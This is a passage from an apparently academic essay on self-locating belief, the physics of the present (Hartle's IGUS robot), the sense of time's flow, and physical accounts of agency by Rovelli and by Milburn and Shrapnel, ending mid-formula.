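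Bermúdez focuses on cases in which the agent does think about the person in danger, who is in fact himself. François believes that François is about to be shot and that François will be safe if he ducks. If he also believed he was somebody else, he would stay where he was. Bermúdez concludes that we can't fully explain why François ducks without a belief he would express with "I". Cappelen and Dever reply that explanations of actions always assume normal conditions. Alex reaches for a glass because she wants water, although she wouldn't if she were tied to her chair, or if she believed that lifting the glass would cause everyone on earth to be tortured. Nobody thinks a full explanation has to mention her beliefs about torture. Similarly, François's knowing who he is may be a normal condition that the explanation doesn't have to mention.

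This reply works against the claim that every explanation must mention a first-person belief, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without whatever connects "François" to the body that has to duck. That connection might be part of how he is built rather than something he believes, and the inventory model seems to rely on this. Tomis Kapitan, who reviewed the 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that someone using a fax machine still has to find the buttons by their direction and distance from their own body. He also notes that the book doesn't discuss deliberation, in which people compare things they themselves could do. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that there are, in the sense he originally meant.

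### The length of an address

We can measure how much information it takes to specify a person's location, however they come to know it. Suppose a complete description of a building shows 1,024 rooms, each containing one person who has just woken up, and all of these people are having exactly the same experiences. Numbering the rooms in binary takes ten digits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each digit is one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it takes ten bits to pick out one person. In general, picking out one of 2*ᵏ* such observers takes *k* bits. If half of the rooms have a view of the sea, someone who opens the curtains and sees it has narrowed the possibilities to 512 rooms and needs nine more bits.

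The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, builds this cost into the comparison of physical theories. He treats a theory as a computer program *q* that generates the whole history of the universe as a string of bits. A second program, *s*, extracts from that string what one observer perceives, such as the images recorded by a camera on a robot. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has perceived so far, he recommends the one with the smallest total,

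Length(*q*) + Length(*s*).

For people, the second part can be short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes another 33. An eighty-year life contains about 25 billion tenths of a second, so picking out a moment takes another 35, which brings the total to 146 bits, or about 18 characters of ordinary computer text. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take around 20,000 characters, though the shortest version might be only a tenth as long. So a theory that puts us at an unremarkable spot in a vast universe needs very little extra length to specify where we are, and simpler laws can easily offset it.

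But the cost can also ruin a theory. Hutter imagines one that just writes out the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111, 1000, ...

A very short program can list every finite string of bits. Joining these strings end to end gives one endless string that contains a complete record of our universe, if such a record is finite. It also contains a record of every other universe that can be described finitely, including ones that match ours until tonight and then differ.

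Suppose an observer's universe has so far produced the bits 1011. The list contains both 10110 and 10111, so the observer can't tell from it whether the next bit will be 0 or 1. To predict the bit, the observer needs to know which entry is right. But the address of 10110 in the list is 22, which is 10110 in binary. The address is as long as the record, so someone who could supply it would already have the prediction. In Hutter's sum, *q* is tiny and *s* is as long as a record of the whole universe.

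### Whether a location can have odds

If all 1,024 people in the building are equally likely to be you, the probability that you are in any particular room is 1/1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰. This probability depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, but the number of bits needed to label a room does not. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) shows how to write down the probability for someone who may be in either of two places. They give half of their confidence to a centred world at each place. The philosopher Adam Elga has defended a general rule of this kind, on which people should divide their confidence equally among observers in the same world whose experiences are exactly alike.

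In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam (2024) argues that neither this rule nor any other is rationally compulsory. Adlam first contrasts Elga's example with ordinary uncertainty about the time. Someone who wakes up without a clock is uncertain about what the world is like, because they woke at 6:40 in some possible worlds and at 7:15 in others, and facts about human sleep bear on which is more likely. In Elga's example, a man who believes that he is Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of Dr Evil with exactly the same experiences. Both men exist in the same world, and no physical process placed him in one body rather than the other, so his odds cannot reflect such a process.

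Defenders of equal odds sometimes answer that observers who bet by them will win more in total. Adlam replies that this assumes total wins are the goal. Suppose that scientists make five copies of a sleeping person, number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year. When the copies wake, each has to bet on its own number before it can learn its size, and since they can't tell themselves apart, they will all bet alike. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, because two of them have that number. If they care more about the heavier copies, and their weights are proportional to their numbers, they should bet on 10, because the copy with that number has 10/18 of the total weight and the two with number 1 have 2/18 between them. The odds follow from whom they care about, and no experiment could show that they had chosen the wrong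 odds. A gambler who has decided to win as much as possible at dice, by contrast, still has to find out how the dice tend to fall.

This matters most for the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. According to *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026), if this interpretation is true, almost all of our beliefs outside fundamental physics are probably beliefs about where we are among the branches. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) holds that the resulting probabilities are objectively grounded, because they come from not knowing one's location in a real structure. Adlam's argument suggests that the structure could be real without determining how to divide one's confidence among the locations in it. Her case seems strong where the odds are supposed to follow from practical success. Someone could still accept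 equal odds as a basic principle of reasoning, and for two exact duplicates it is hard to think of a more natural one. But they would be adding that principle to the physics, as Hutter does when he assumes, in his defence of simple theories, that our location is random.

### Whether physics is missing a fact

In his Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observes that the physical world as science conceives it contains no points of view. Arnold Zuboff quotes him as saying that, once the description of that world is finished, "there seems to remain one fact which has not been expressed", the fact that he is Thomas Nagel. Nagel means that, of all the people in the description, this one is the subject of his experiences, not just that his name is Thomas Nagel. This raises the question of what makes that person him.

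One answer appeals to the meaning of the word "I". "I am Thomas Nagel" is true whenever Thomas Nagel says it, and the description already includes him and his remarks. Nagel finds this unsatisfactory, and Robert Stalnaker agrees in *On Thomas Nagel's Objective Self* (2007) that we need to say more about how a point of view fits into an objective world.

Suppose we try to supply the missing fact by writing at the end of the gods' book, "The god on the tallest mountain is the one at the centre." Both gods read the sentence, but it helps only a god who already knows whether he is the one at the centre. The same would be true of any other sentence that meant the same to both gods. So it seems that a better physical theory couldn't fill the gap.

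Lewis points out that a map misrepresents the countryside if it leaves out the railways, but a map made to be carried around misrepresents nothing by leaving out the dot for its own location. On Ismael's account of the "you are here" mark, the person carrying the map has to supply the link between the map and the world. A physical description can include this link. When Perry realised that he was the messy shopper, something changed in his brain, and the change made him stop and reach for the sack. A complete description would include all of that, and a physicist could infer from it what Perry had realised. But having the description wouldn't put the physicist, or anyone else, in Perry's state.

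The alternative is to accept private facts that each person can grasp only from their own first-person perspective, and then physics would really be incomplete. Perry admits he has no conclusive argument against such facts. But the examples don't seem to require them, since the link already explains why the shopper stopped and why Lingens needs more than books. Hutter's two programs fit this view well. Every observer in a universe can use the same *q*, and only *s* differs. Nora needs both to predict what she will see, so a theory of the world alone is not enough for that, but this is a fact about using the theory. Stalnaker separately takes up whether the same approach could also explain what experiences feel like.

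Nagel's question may still seem partly unanswered, as if he could have been someone else in the description and something must have determined which person he is. If Adlam is right that no process assigns people to bodies, then nothing determined this, and no cause is missing from physics.

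## A robot that has a past, a present and a future

If physics leaves out no fact about who and where one is, it should be possible to describe in purely physical terms a system that has a past, a present and a future. James Hartle did this with a simple robot. The robot is an example of an IGUS, a concept that he and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann had originally introduced to free quantum mechanics from its dependence on observers.

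### Observers inside the universe

In the two-slit experiment, an electron passes through a barrier with two slits and lands on a screen. The probability that it lands at a given point differs from the sum of the probabilities of its getting there through each slit, so physicists can't assign probabilities to the two routes unless some apparatus measures which one the electron took. Textbook quantum mechanics treats such measurements as basic and places the observer outside the system. In *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*, which they first presented in 1989, Gell-Mann and Hartle (2018) object that this can't work for the universe as a whole, because nothing is outside the universe and it contained no observers in its early stages.

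They assign probabilities to whole histories instead, provided that the histories decohere, meaning that the ordinary rules of probability hold for them at least approximately. A measurement is then just a strong correlation. When a uranium nucleus decays deep underground and leaves a track in mica, the track measures the direction of the decay, even if nobody ever digs it up. According to *Quantum Buzzwords* (2020), the theory also gives probabilities for the position of the Moon whether or not an IGUS is looking at it.

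Observers are physical systems inside this universe. In *What are the Realities?*, Hartle (2021) describes an information gathering and utilizing system (IGUS) as one that acquires information about its surroundings, uses regularities in that information to build and update a model of them (a schema), and acts on the schema's predictions. People, societies, bacteria, self-driving cars and thermostats are all examples. The definition seems loose, since Hartle also says that some IGUSes have no schema. It also doesn't specify which IGUSes make choices, which is a question for thermodynamic models of choice. But it does exclude an observer that gathers information and never uses it, such as one the philosopher Huw Price has imagined. Hartle thinks the concept is useful because it keeps many features of a human observer but leaves out consciousness, which is hard to characterise physically.

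Gell-Mann and Hartle suggest that IGUSes evolved because prediction helps organisms survive. IGUSes track things like the paths of large objects because these are regular enough to predict. On this account, observers have no special role in the laws of physics.

### Four registers and two computations

Hartle's 2004 robot has *n* + 1 memory registers, labelled *P*₀ to *P*ₙ, and each holds one image of the robot's surroundings. At intervals of τ∗, measured by its own clock, the robot erases the oldest image, in *P*ₙ, moves every other image along by one register, and puts a new image in *P*₀. It has to move the older images first, because copying *P*₀ into *P*₁ at the start would overwrite the image in *P*₁ before the robot had moved it.

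Suppose a robot with four registers takes an image every tenth of a second while a ball rolls towards it across the sand. Each image records only the ball's distance in centimetres.

| Robot's clock | *P*₀ | *P*₁ | *P*₂ | *P*₃ | Image just erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | none |
| 0.4 s | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.5 s | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.6 s | 75 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |

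The robot carries out two computations, which Hartle calls *U* and *C*. *U* uses all four registers to update the schema. At 0.5 seconds the ball has been coming 5 centimetres closer at each step, so *U* adds this speed to the schema. *C* uses the schema and the newest image, but has no direct access to the three older images. It subtracts 5 from 75, predicts that the ball will be 70 centimetres away at the next step, and decides whether the robot should move.

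At 0.6 seconds the new image shows the ball at 75 centimetres again, because it has hit a stone. The prediction was wrong, so *U* has to revise the schema. By now the robot has lost its images of the ball at 100, 95 and 90 centimetres, but the schema can still include the fact that the ball came from a metre away. It can also include general rules, such as that objects usually fall, which the robot's builders wired in or the robot worked out long ago.

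*U* stands for "unconscious" and *C* for "conscious", although Hartle uses these words only as shorthand for the mechanical description. In the same shorthand, the robot experiences the present in *P*₀, remembers the past in *P*₁ to *P*₃, and predicts the future. Images enter the registers automatically, as footprints form in sand, but the robot has to calculate its predictions. Hartle acknowledges that the robot is far simpler than a person. People can deliberately recall old memories, for example, and don't store them in a neat row.

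### The robot's present in spacetime

In a spacetime diagram, the robot is a worldline with a tick every τ∗. Its present at any point is the image in *P*₀ at that point. Since the image stays the same from one tick to the next, the present lasts for a short interval. Every point on the worldline has a present in this sense, so no point is special.

The robot's present can include things as they were at very different times, so it is not a slice of the universe at a single moment. An image the robot takes of the beach at night may show a lamp 30 metres away as it was a ten-millionth of a second earlier, and the Andromeda galaxy as it was about two million years earlier. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, but they all agree about which image is in *P*₀ when the robot's clock shows 0.5 seconds. The block universe can therefore contain the robot's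 present without a privileged now, just as it contains the charge in the robot's battery at each moment.

### When two robots can share a present

Suppose that Alice and Bob are two of these robots. Alice sends Bob a description of the image in her *P*₀, and Bob compares it with his own and replies. Hartle gives three conditions under which they will go on agreeing about what is happening now:

1. The things they are watching change slowly compared with τ∗.
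2. They move relative to each other at much less than the speed of light.
3. Light takes much less than τ∗ to travel between them.

For people, τ∗ is about 0.1 seconds, roughly the shortest gap at which they can tell two flashes apart. In that time light travels 30,000 kilometres. It crosses a ten-metre room in about a three-millionth of τ∗, so two people in the room easily meet the third condition. For people on opposite sides of the Earth, a radio signal that follows the surface for 20,000 kilometres takes 0.067 seconds, or two thirds of τ∗. A signal from the Moon takes about 1.3 seconds, so an astronaut's report of what is happening "now" arrives 13 images late.

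Hartle contrasts this with a newscaster on Trantor, the capital of a galactic empire, who wants to broadcast a programme called "The Galaxy Today". News has just arrived from the planet Terminus, 60,000 light years away. The events happened 60,000 years ago in the galaxy's frame of reference, but within the last 24 hours for an observer moving at very nearly the speed of light. If the newscaster adopted the galaxy's frame, the programme would have to be called "The Galaxy 60,000 Years Ago", and viewers on Terminus would see it 120,000 years after the events. The Global Positioning System has a smaller version of the same problem. It has to locate things to within a few metres, so its operators correct all the clocks to match one at sea level.

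In ordinary life, the senses cause more disagreement about what is simultaneous than relativity does, as Weatherall (2020) notes in *Essay Review of What Makes Time Special?*, which discusses a book by the philosopher Craig Callender. In *Time Lost, Time Regained*, Callender describes an extreme case, a retired pilot known as PH whose sight and hearing went out of sync after a small stroke. PH hears people speak before he sees their lips move, and a voice has to reach him more than 200 milliseconds after the lip movements for the two to seem simultaneous. But the McGurk illusion, in which mismatched lip movements change the syllable a person hears, is strongest for him when the lip movements come more than 200 milliseconds after the sound. His brain seems to align sight and sound differently for judging their order and for recognising speech. Hartle's robot has a single *P*₀, so it can't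 represent a present divided in this way.

### Why the robot doesn't remember the future

A robot that remembered the future would have images in *P*₁ to *P*₃ of events later than the one in *P*₀. The basic laws are symmetric in time, so they allow this, but two features of our universe prevent it in practice.

One is that the robot, like Nora, sees only events in its past light cone. Hartle adds that the robot must also see at suitable wavelengths. Radiation left over from the hot early universe fills space and carries no information about the robot's surroundings. Hardly any of it is visible light, but a robot that saw by microwaves would find it almost equally bright in every direction and couldn't make out anything else.

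The robot also erases an image at every step. One bit of memory may hold a 0 or a 1 before the robot erases it, but it ends up in the same standard state either way. Since the laws never turn two different microstates into one, the difference has to pass into the surroundings, usually as heat. By the formula *S = k log W*, halving the number of states open to the memory lowers its entropy by *k* log 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked this out in 1961. At room temperature the minimum is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per bit, but it gives the process a direction in time.

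Storing an image doesn't have to raise entropy, but it usually does, as when light hits a retina. Hartle compares erasure in reverse to bits of eggshell reassembling into an egg. To build a robot in which images moved from future to past, engineers would have to reverse the rise of entropy in the robot and in everything it observed. Doing this for a day would mean reversing every molecule and photon within about 20 billion kilometres, roughly the distance light travels in that time.

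An isolated robot might avoid erasure by computing reversibly, but Hartle doubts that a robot and a realistic environment could do so together. Erasure also doesn't explain why the robot's surroundings contain so much information about their past. That depends on the low entropy of the early universe. According to Hartle, the matter and radiation in the region we can now see had an entropy of about 10⁸⁰, in units of *k*, about 400,000 years after the big bang. If all that matter had been in a black hole, the entropy would have been about 10¹²⁰.

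### Robots with other presents

Hartle also describes three robots that sort the same images differently. At 0.5 seconds, the registers in the example hold 75, 80, 85 and 90.

The split-screen robot sends two images to *C*, perhaps those in *P*₀ and *P*₂. Its present consists of the ball at 75 centimetres and the ball at 85, equally vivid. The always-behind robot sends *C* only an older image. If that image is in *P*₂, the robot experiences the ball at 85 and remembers it at 90, but it also has records of the ball at 80 and 75, which it hasn't experienced yet. In a sense it remembers its own future, although all four images are of past events. Anyone talking to it would find it slow and its information out of date. The no-schema robot has no *U* and sends all the images to *C* equally, so it would recall everything in its registers as vividly as the present.

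Engineers could build any of these robots, so the division into past, present and future doesn't follow from the laws of physics. *Classical and quantum framing of the Now* (Hartle, 2014) concludes that the now comes from a way of organising information that the laws allow but don't require. This argument assumes that whatever image reaches *C* counts as the robot's present. Someone could reply that the always-behind robot's present is still the image in *P*₀, and that *C* works with old data. The robots show that different systems can use their records differently, but whether they also have different presents depends on accepting Hartle's definition.

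Hartle suggests that evolution favours the way people organise their experience because the laws of physics are local, so the most recent nearby data are usually the best guide to what will happen next. A frog that wants to catch a fly needs to know where the fly is now and how fast it is moving. An always-behind frog would tend to miss, a split-screen frog would waste attention on old positions, and a no-schema frog would have too much data to get through. If the laws made an object's next position also depend on where it had been at certain earlier times, a split-screen frog might do better. Hartle therefore conjectures that all small, localised IGUSes that evolve under local laws divide time into past, present and future, on other planets as well as on Earth.

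This seems plausible, but we have no IGUSes from another planet to test it on. The always-behind frog might also do better than Hartle suggests, because *U* still has access to the newest image and could put the fly's latest position into the schema. People may also experience events slightly late. *Physical Time Within Human Time* (Gruber, Block and Montemayor, 2022) reports that some processing, particularly for awareness, may take about half a second, and that professional runners can feel their legs leave the starting blocks before they hear the gun.

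### A person who can return to the recent past

Hartle thought that a virtual-reality suit might give people some idea of what it would be like to be one of these robots. Gruber and Smith (2018) tried this in *An Experimental Information Gathering and Utilization Systems (IGUS) Robot*. They started with the split-screen robot, using a headset to show two scenes side by side, between 0.1 and 3 seconds apart in time. The wearer saw two slightly different pictures of the same thing rather than experiencing two presents at once, found this confusing, and didn't feel immersed in either picture.

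They then built a version that let the wearer switch between the present and a replay. A camera on the wearer's chest recorded a wide view, and a computer in a backpack stored it. Sensors tracked the wearer's head, so during a replay the wearer could look around and see parts of the scene they had missed the first time. The camera had to be on the chest because footage from a headset camera would also have replayed the wearer's old head movements.

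Seven people tried the device. Each watched an experimenter lay out three rows of dominoes and, during the third row, pressed a button to see the second row again. Afterwards, all seven agreed with the researchers' statements that seeing the second row again was "just as real as the first time" and that during the replay it seemed like they were "there". Gruber and Smith conclude that the participants experienced the same present at two points on their worldlines, and that this supports Hartle's account.

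The experiment shows that a good replay can feel like being there, but it doesn't seem to show much more. It had few participants and no comparison with an ordinary video, and both statements invited agreement. The wearer's brain also worked in the usual way throughout. It treated the newest light to reach the eyes, which came from the headset, as the newest information. Only the combination of person and headset resembled one of Hartle's other robots, though Gruber and Smith do count that combination as the robot. In the later paper, Gruber and colleagues themselves say the device doesn't prove that the moving present is an illusion.

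### From sorting data to a sense of flow

Hartle identifies the flow of time with the movement of images into and out of *P*₀. This describes how the robot handles data, but it doesn't explain why the robot would think that time was passing. The schema represents the ball as moving, but nothing in the robot represents that the image of the ball at 80 centimetres used to be the robot's present, or that the robot had expected to see the ball at 70 next and saw it at 75. People notice such things, and according to Ismael, this is why time seems to pass for them.

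In *What Makes Time Special?* (2017), Callender tries to fill the gap by adding to the robot. Savitt's review of the book lists four additions. The robot must arrange its memories in a single order. It must have a concept of itself as something that lasts, so that it takes the robot that saw 80 to be the robot that now sees 75. It must also be able to consider how things look from other times, and have a sense of being able to act. A robot with all four could tell a continuing story about itself, in which anticipated events keep turning into memories. Callender writes, "You are always the leading edge of the story," a line quoted in Balashov's (2018) review of the book.

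*Going 'Humean' on the Flow of Time* (Callender and Aspirichaga, 2023) compares this with David Hume's account of causes. People who watch one billiard ball strike another think that the first forces the second to move. Hume held that they have seen the pattern so often that they expect it, and mistake their expectation for a necessity in the world. Similarly, a person at every moment has a remembered past, a perceived present and an anticipated future, and projects this division onto the world. Callender and Aspirichaga use this stream of experience to explain why people believe in an objective flow of time, whereas believers explain the experience by the flow.

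Callender's account of the sense of flow relies heavily on the lasting self. In *So It Goes*, the philosopher David Velleman calls the enduring self an illusion, and Callender and Aspirichaga take from his work the idea that people regard themselves as persisting through time. Some evidence links this sense of a lasting self to the sense of flow. Gruber and colleagues quote a patient with schizophrenia who said that time "falls apart and no longer progresses", leaving only separate nows, and that different selves appeared and vanished from moment to moment with no connection between them. The patient's sense of self and sense of flow broke down together, as Callender's account would predict. But this is one person's report, and it doesn't show that the loss of the self caused the loss of flow.

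Weatherall accepts most of Callender's account but thinks it leaves something out. People represent themselves at successive points on their worldlines, but wherever they are, they will also soon be somewhere else, and Weatherall doesn't see how telling a story could make that happen. If Weatherall is asking what carries a person along a worldline, the question seems to have no answer, because nothing moves along a worldline the way a body moves through space. But the feeling of being carried along still needs an explanation, and a story about oneself may be too intellectual to explain it. Callender and Aspirichaga partly agree. They point out that students who learn about puzzles of identity don't stop feeling that time passes, and they suggest that a more basic sense of being a subject and an agent also contributes to the feeling.

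Balashov raises a different difficulty, about how people persist through time. Suppose that he had breakfast in the morning and is typing at noon. If he is wholly present at both times, the same person is related to both breakfast and typing, and neither relation is privileged in a block universe, so it is unclear what makes noon his perspective. Balashov thinks that the usual account of "now" as an indexical works only if people have parts in time as well as in space, so that the part at noon does the typing and has the noon perspective. Callender treats the two views of persistence as different descriptions of the same world. Hartle's robot fits either description, since its registers have definite contents at each time under both.

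### Whether experiences of time are illusions

Gruber and colleagues extend the robot in another way, by giving it two versions of each experience of time, one that matches physics and one that is an illusion but helps the robot function. They put the experience of motion among the illusions, partly because they think a block universe contains no motion, and partly because vision may take in only about 10 to 13 separate samples a second, with the brain adding the movement. In one experiment they cite, people saw a picture of a cup and then, after a blank interval, a picture of a different cup. They had a strong impression of seeing the change happen when the interval was 0.2 seconds, but when it was 5 seconds they knew only that a change must have occurred.

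Callender and Aspirichaga reply that a block universe does contain motion. The ball, for example, is at 80 centimetres and then at 75. A drawing of the block can represent change without changing itself. People sometimes see motion that isn't there or misjudge the length of an interval, but their experiences of order, duration and motion are usually fairly accurate. Callender cites an estimate that people judge short durations to within about 10 per cent. The experiment with the cups shows how the brain produces an impression of change, but that impression can still usually be correct.

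Callender and Aspirichaga think that flow differs from motion because physics has no division into past, present and future around a special now, and people may only infer this division rather than experience it directly. Gruber and colleagues miss this difference when they treat motion and flow as illusions of the same kind. *Physical time within human time*, a commentary with the same title as their paper, also objects to their talk of "two times", one in the brain and one outside, since someone who sees a curved banana as straight doesn't have a second, straight banana in their brain.

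Savitt doubts that physics leaves out the passage of time. *P*₀ receives one image after another, and if passage is just this succession, then time passes in the robot's world. If the registers never updated, no extra equipment would lead the robot to believe in passage. Defenders of the block universe can accept this view of passage, since they already hold that the image of the ball at 75 centimetres comes after the image at 80. On this view, the robot would be right to believe that time passes, as people are on Ismael's account.

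## What makes a physical system an agent

Hartle's definition of an IGUS covers thermostats as well as people, and it doesn't distinguish systems that make choices from those that don't. Which of these systems count as agents depends partly on what we mean by "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes a very broad sense in which anything that affects something else is an agent, so agents are nearly everywhere. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for a being that acts intentionally.

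Most accounts of agency have taken human beings as their model. Elisabeth Pacherie observes that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. *Why people are atypical agents* recommends starting instead with simple goal-seeking systems governed by feedback, such as insects. It treats these as the standard examples of agents and counts people as agents only by extension, as it does countries and corporations.

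We can compare the physical accounts by trying them on a rock falling from a cliff onto the beach, a thermostat, a bacterium, a chess program and Nora at the fork. The bacterium swims towards food by comparing the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a few seconds ago, and turning less often while the concentration is rising. The way people talk about these systems doesn't settle whether they are agents. As *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) points out, we can describe a thermostat as intending to keep a room at a constant temperature without believing that it has any intentions.

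### Agency as a gap in the description

The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that to call something an agent is to disregard some of the physical links that govern it. For example, a gas heats up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or a wind drives a mass of air down a mountainside. A physicist who writes "if an agent compresses the gas" means "whenever something compresses the gas", and starts the description there without asking what led to the compression. The agent is whatever the description starts with. A fuller description would include the missing links, so agents don't break any physical laws.

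Rovelli distinguishes five kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | What governs its behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | anything at all, since we disregard the reasons | a meteorite that hits the Moon |
| Internal | complex internal workings that we could reconstruct | a computer that controls a door |
| Random | genuinely probabilistic laws | a quantum system |
| Independent | internal workings too complex for us to reconstruct | a man deciding whether to open a door |
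| Supernatural | neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws | none, if current physics is right |

The falling rock is an external agent for someone who studies the beach and ignores the cliff. The thermostat is an internal agent, and so is the chess program, which Rovelli uses as an example. Nora is an independent agent. The bacterium seems to be one too, but it would become an internal agent if biologists could reconstruct everything that makes it turn. So the classification depends on what the people describing a system know. A thundercloud's internal workings are also too complex for us to reconstruct, so something besides independence in this sense must distinguish Nora from a thundercloud.

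Independent agents interest Rovelli most, because they seem able to choose between alternatives. Suppose an agent can do any of *N* things between the times *tₐ* and *t_b*. Let *Qᵢ*(*t*) be the macroscopic history of the world, including the agent, if it does the *i*-th of them. Rovelli's condition for a choice is that these histories branch:

*Qᵢ*(*t*) = *Qⱼ*(*t*) for all *i* and *j*, when *t* < *tₐ*
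*Qᵢ*(*t*) ≠ *Qⱼ*(*t*) for some *i* and *j*, when *t* > *t_b*.

For Nora, *N* is 2. The two histories match until she hesitates, and later she is on the dunes in one and on the path to the village in the other. This is compatible with determinism, because some of the microstates that fit the macrostate in which she hesitates lead to her going left and others to her going right.

Rovelli counts values, memories and rules as macroscopic facts. If Nora's values and memories are enough to determine her choice, her histories don't branch, and she is an internal agent like the chess program. If they aren't enough, microscopic details determine what she chooses. An awkward consequence is that the better Nora's reasons explain what she does, the less independent she is, so independent agency covers only what her reasons leave undetermined.

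### The entropy cost of a choice

Someone who sees Nora on the dunes learns which of the two histories is actual. In general, picking one of *N* alternatives produces log₂ *N* bits of information. Rovelli argues that producing this information requires a rise in entropy, and illustrates the idea with a model of two bodies exchanging heat.

Body *A*, the agent, has heat capacity *C* and temperature *T_A*. Body *W*, the world, has a lower temperature *T_W* and consists of *N* parts. *A* passes heat to one part of *W* about once every *t*₀ seconds. *A* cools over a time *τ* much longer than *t*₀, while the parts of *W* share any extra heat among themselves in much less than *t*₀.

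1. Between one exchange and the next, *A* cools by a fraction *t*₀/*τ* of its temperature. Each exchange therefore carries an amount of heat *q* = *C T_A t*₀/*τ*.
2. Before an exchange, every part of *W* has the same energy *E*. Just afterwards, one part has *E* + *q* and the others still have *E*. Since it could have been any of the *N* parts, there are *N* histories that match before the exchange and differ after it, as the branching condition requires.
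3. *A* loses entropy *q*/*T_A*, and *W* gains the larger amount *q*/*T_W*. The total rises by Δ*S* = *q*/*T_W* − *q*/*T_A* = *C* (*t*₀/*τ*) (*T_A* − *T_W*)/*T_W*.
4. One bit corresponds to an entropy of *k* ln 2, the amount in Landauer's result, where ln is the natural logarithm. So log₂ *N* bits correspond to *k* ln *N*.
5. The information must be less than the rise in entropy, so *k* ln *N* < Δ*S*, or *N* < exp(Δ*S*/*k*).

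Rovelli writes the bound as a power of 2, which is equivalent if we measure entropy in bits. Under the usual law of cooling, *q* would depend on the difference between the two temperatures rather than on *T_A* alone. That would change the size of *q*, but the bound in step 5 would still hold.

If *A* and *W* are at the same temperature, Δ*S* is zero and the bound leaves no room for alternatives. A choice between two needs Δ*S* > *k* ln 2, which we can rearrange as

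*C*(*T_A* − *T_W*) > (*τ*/*t*₀) *k T_W* ln 2.

Because *τ* is much longer than *t*₀, the agent's excess thermal energy, on the left, must be far greater than *kT_W*, roughly the thermal energy of a single molecule in the world.

Suppose that *A* is at 310 kelvin, about the temperature of a human body, and *W* is at 300 kelvin. Choosing between two parts then requires exchanging at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and choosing among a million requires about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A gram of water releases more than a billion times the larger amount when it cools by a billionth of a degree. The bound therefore constrains something the size of a molecule, but anything large enough to see can meet it easily.

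An ember that warms one of ten patches of sand meets the branching condition and produces about 3.3 bits, but the consequences of warming a particular patch have no influence on which patch it warms. It would have warmed the same one even if someone's coat had been lying there. Rovelli nevertheless describes such a system as one that chooses. An ice cube also meets the condition, since it draws heat from one of ten warmer patches, leaves that patch colder than the rest and raises the total entropy. Nora, by contrast, thinks about the weather before she goes left, and might have gone right if it had looked like rain.

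Rovelli answers that we don't need to distinguish these cases in physics. Microscopic fluctuations might settle the outcome, or a calculation based on memories and values might, but either way, anyone who speaks of a choice is disregarding some physical links. This seems right if we are asking where the information comes from. But the calculation is what distinguishes Nora from the ember, so the model describes what an unpredictable choice physically requires and leaves out what makes it a choice.

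The model does show how closely actions resemble records. Rovelli adapted it from an earlier model of memory, in which the world leaves a trace on a system, whereas in an action the system leaves a trace on the world. Nora's footprints are both a record in the sand and an effect of her walking. Memory and action both need a temperature difference, or something similar, to drive them and a trace that lasts for a while, so a world in complete thermal equilibrium would contain no memories or agents.

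### A machine that learns what its actions do

Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, ask for much more than branching. What they call a causal agent has at least six features:

1. It is a finite system with a location, and it exchanges energy with its surroundings.
2. It stays in a steady state away from thermal equilibrium by drawing on a low-entropy source of energy, such as a battery.
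3. It has sensors, whose states the world changes.
4. It has actuators, which change the state of the world.
5. It has a memory that stores its sensor readings and its actions.
6. It has a learning component, which comes to represent how the readings depend on the actions.

The rock meets almost none of these conditions. A thermostat has a sensor and an actuator, but the connection between them is fixed, so it doesn't learn. Milburn and Shrapnel mention such a hard-wired reflex as one way to link measurements to actions, but assume that their own agent learns.

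Sensors and actuators differ in how they use energy. A sensor stays in a low-energy state until the world does work on it, as when someone presses a doorbell button. An actuator stays in a high-energy state, like a drawn bow, and does work on the world when something inside the agent releases it. Heat occasionally makes either one switch at the wrong moment. If a sensor's rate of jumping to its triggered state is a tenth of its rate of jumping back, it spends about an eleventh of its time giving false alarms.

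Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023), in a later paper with the same title, give a simple example. An agent fires particles up a small hill. Slow ones come back, and fast ones go over the top and take their energy with them. At first the agent fires slow and fast particles equally often. It records each shot and whether the particle returned. Each time a particle doesn't return, feedback reduces the probability *p* of a fast shot to (1 − *λ*)*p*, where *λ* is a fixed fraction. If *λ* is 0.2, *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first loss, to 0.32 after the second and to about 0.05 after the tenth. The agent ends up firing almost only slow particles and wastes very little energy.

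One could object that this agent has only stopped a habit that used a lot of resources. A more elaborate version comes closer to what people call learning. It sends a copy of each action record to an emulator, a device that predicts the next sensor reading. The agent then compares the prediction with the actual reading, and any mismatch changes the emulator's settings.

With two possible actions and two possible readings, the emulator has four possible rules: the reading is always 1, always 0, the same as the action, or its opposite. If the reading never changes, the hill is either too high for any particle to cross or too low to stop one, and the agent can't control what it senses. Under the other two rules, the agent can control the reading through its choice of action. In the simplest learning machine, each rule corresponds to a region of values for two adjustable settings.

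With two actuators there are 16 rules. Milburn and Shrapnel use a standard result from learning theory to estimate how much evidence an agent needs to pick one. If a rule has fitted at least

(1/*ε*)(ln(1/*δ*) + ln 16)

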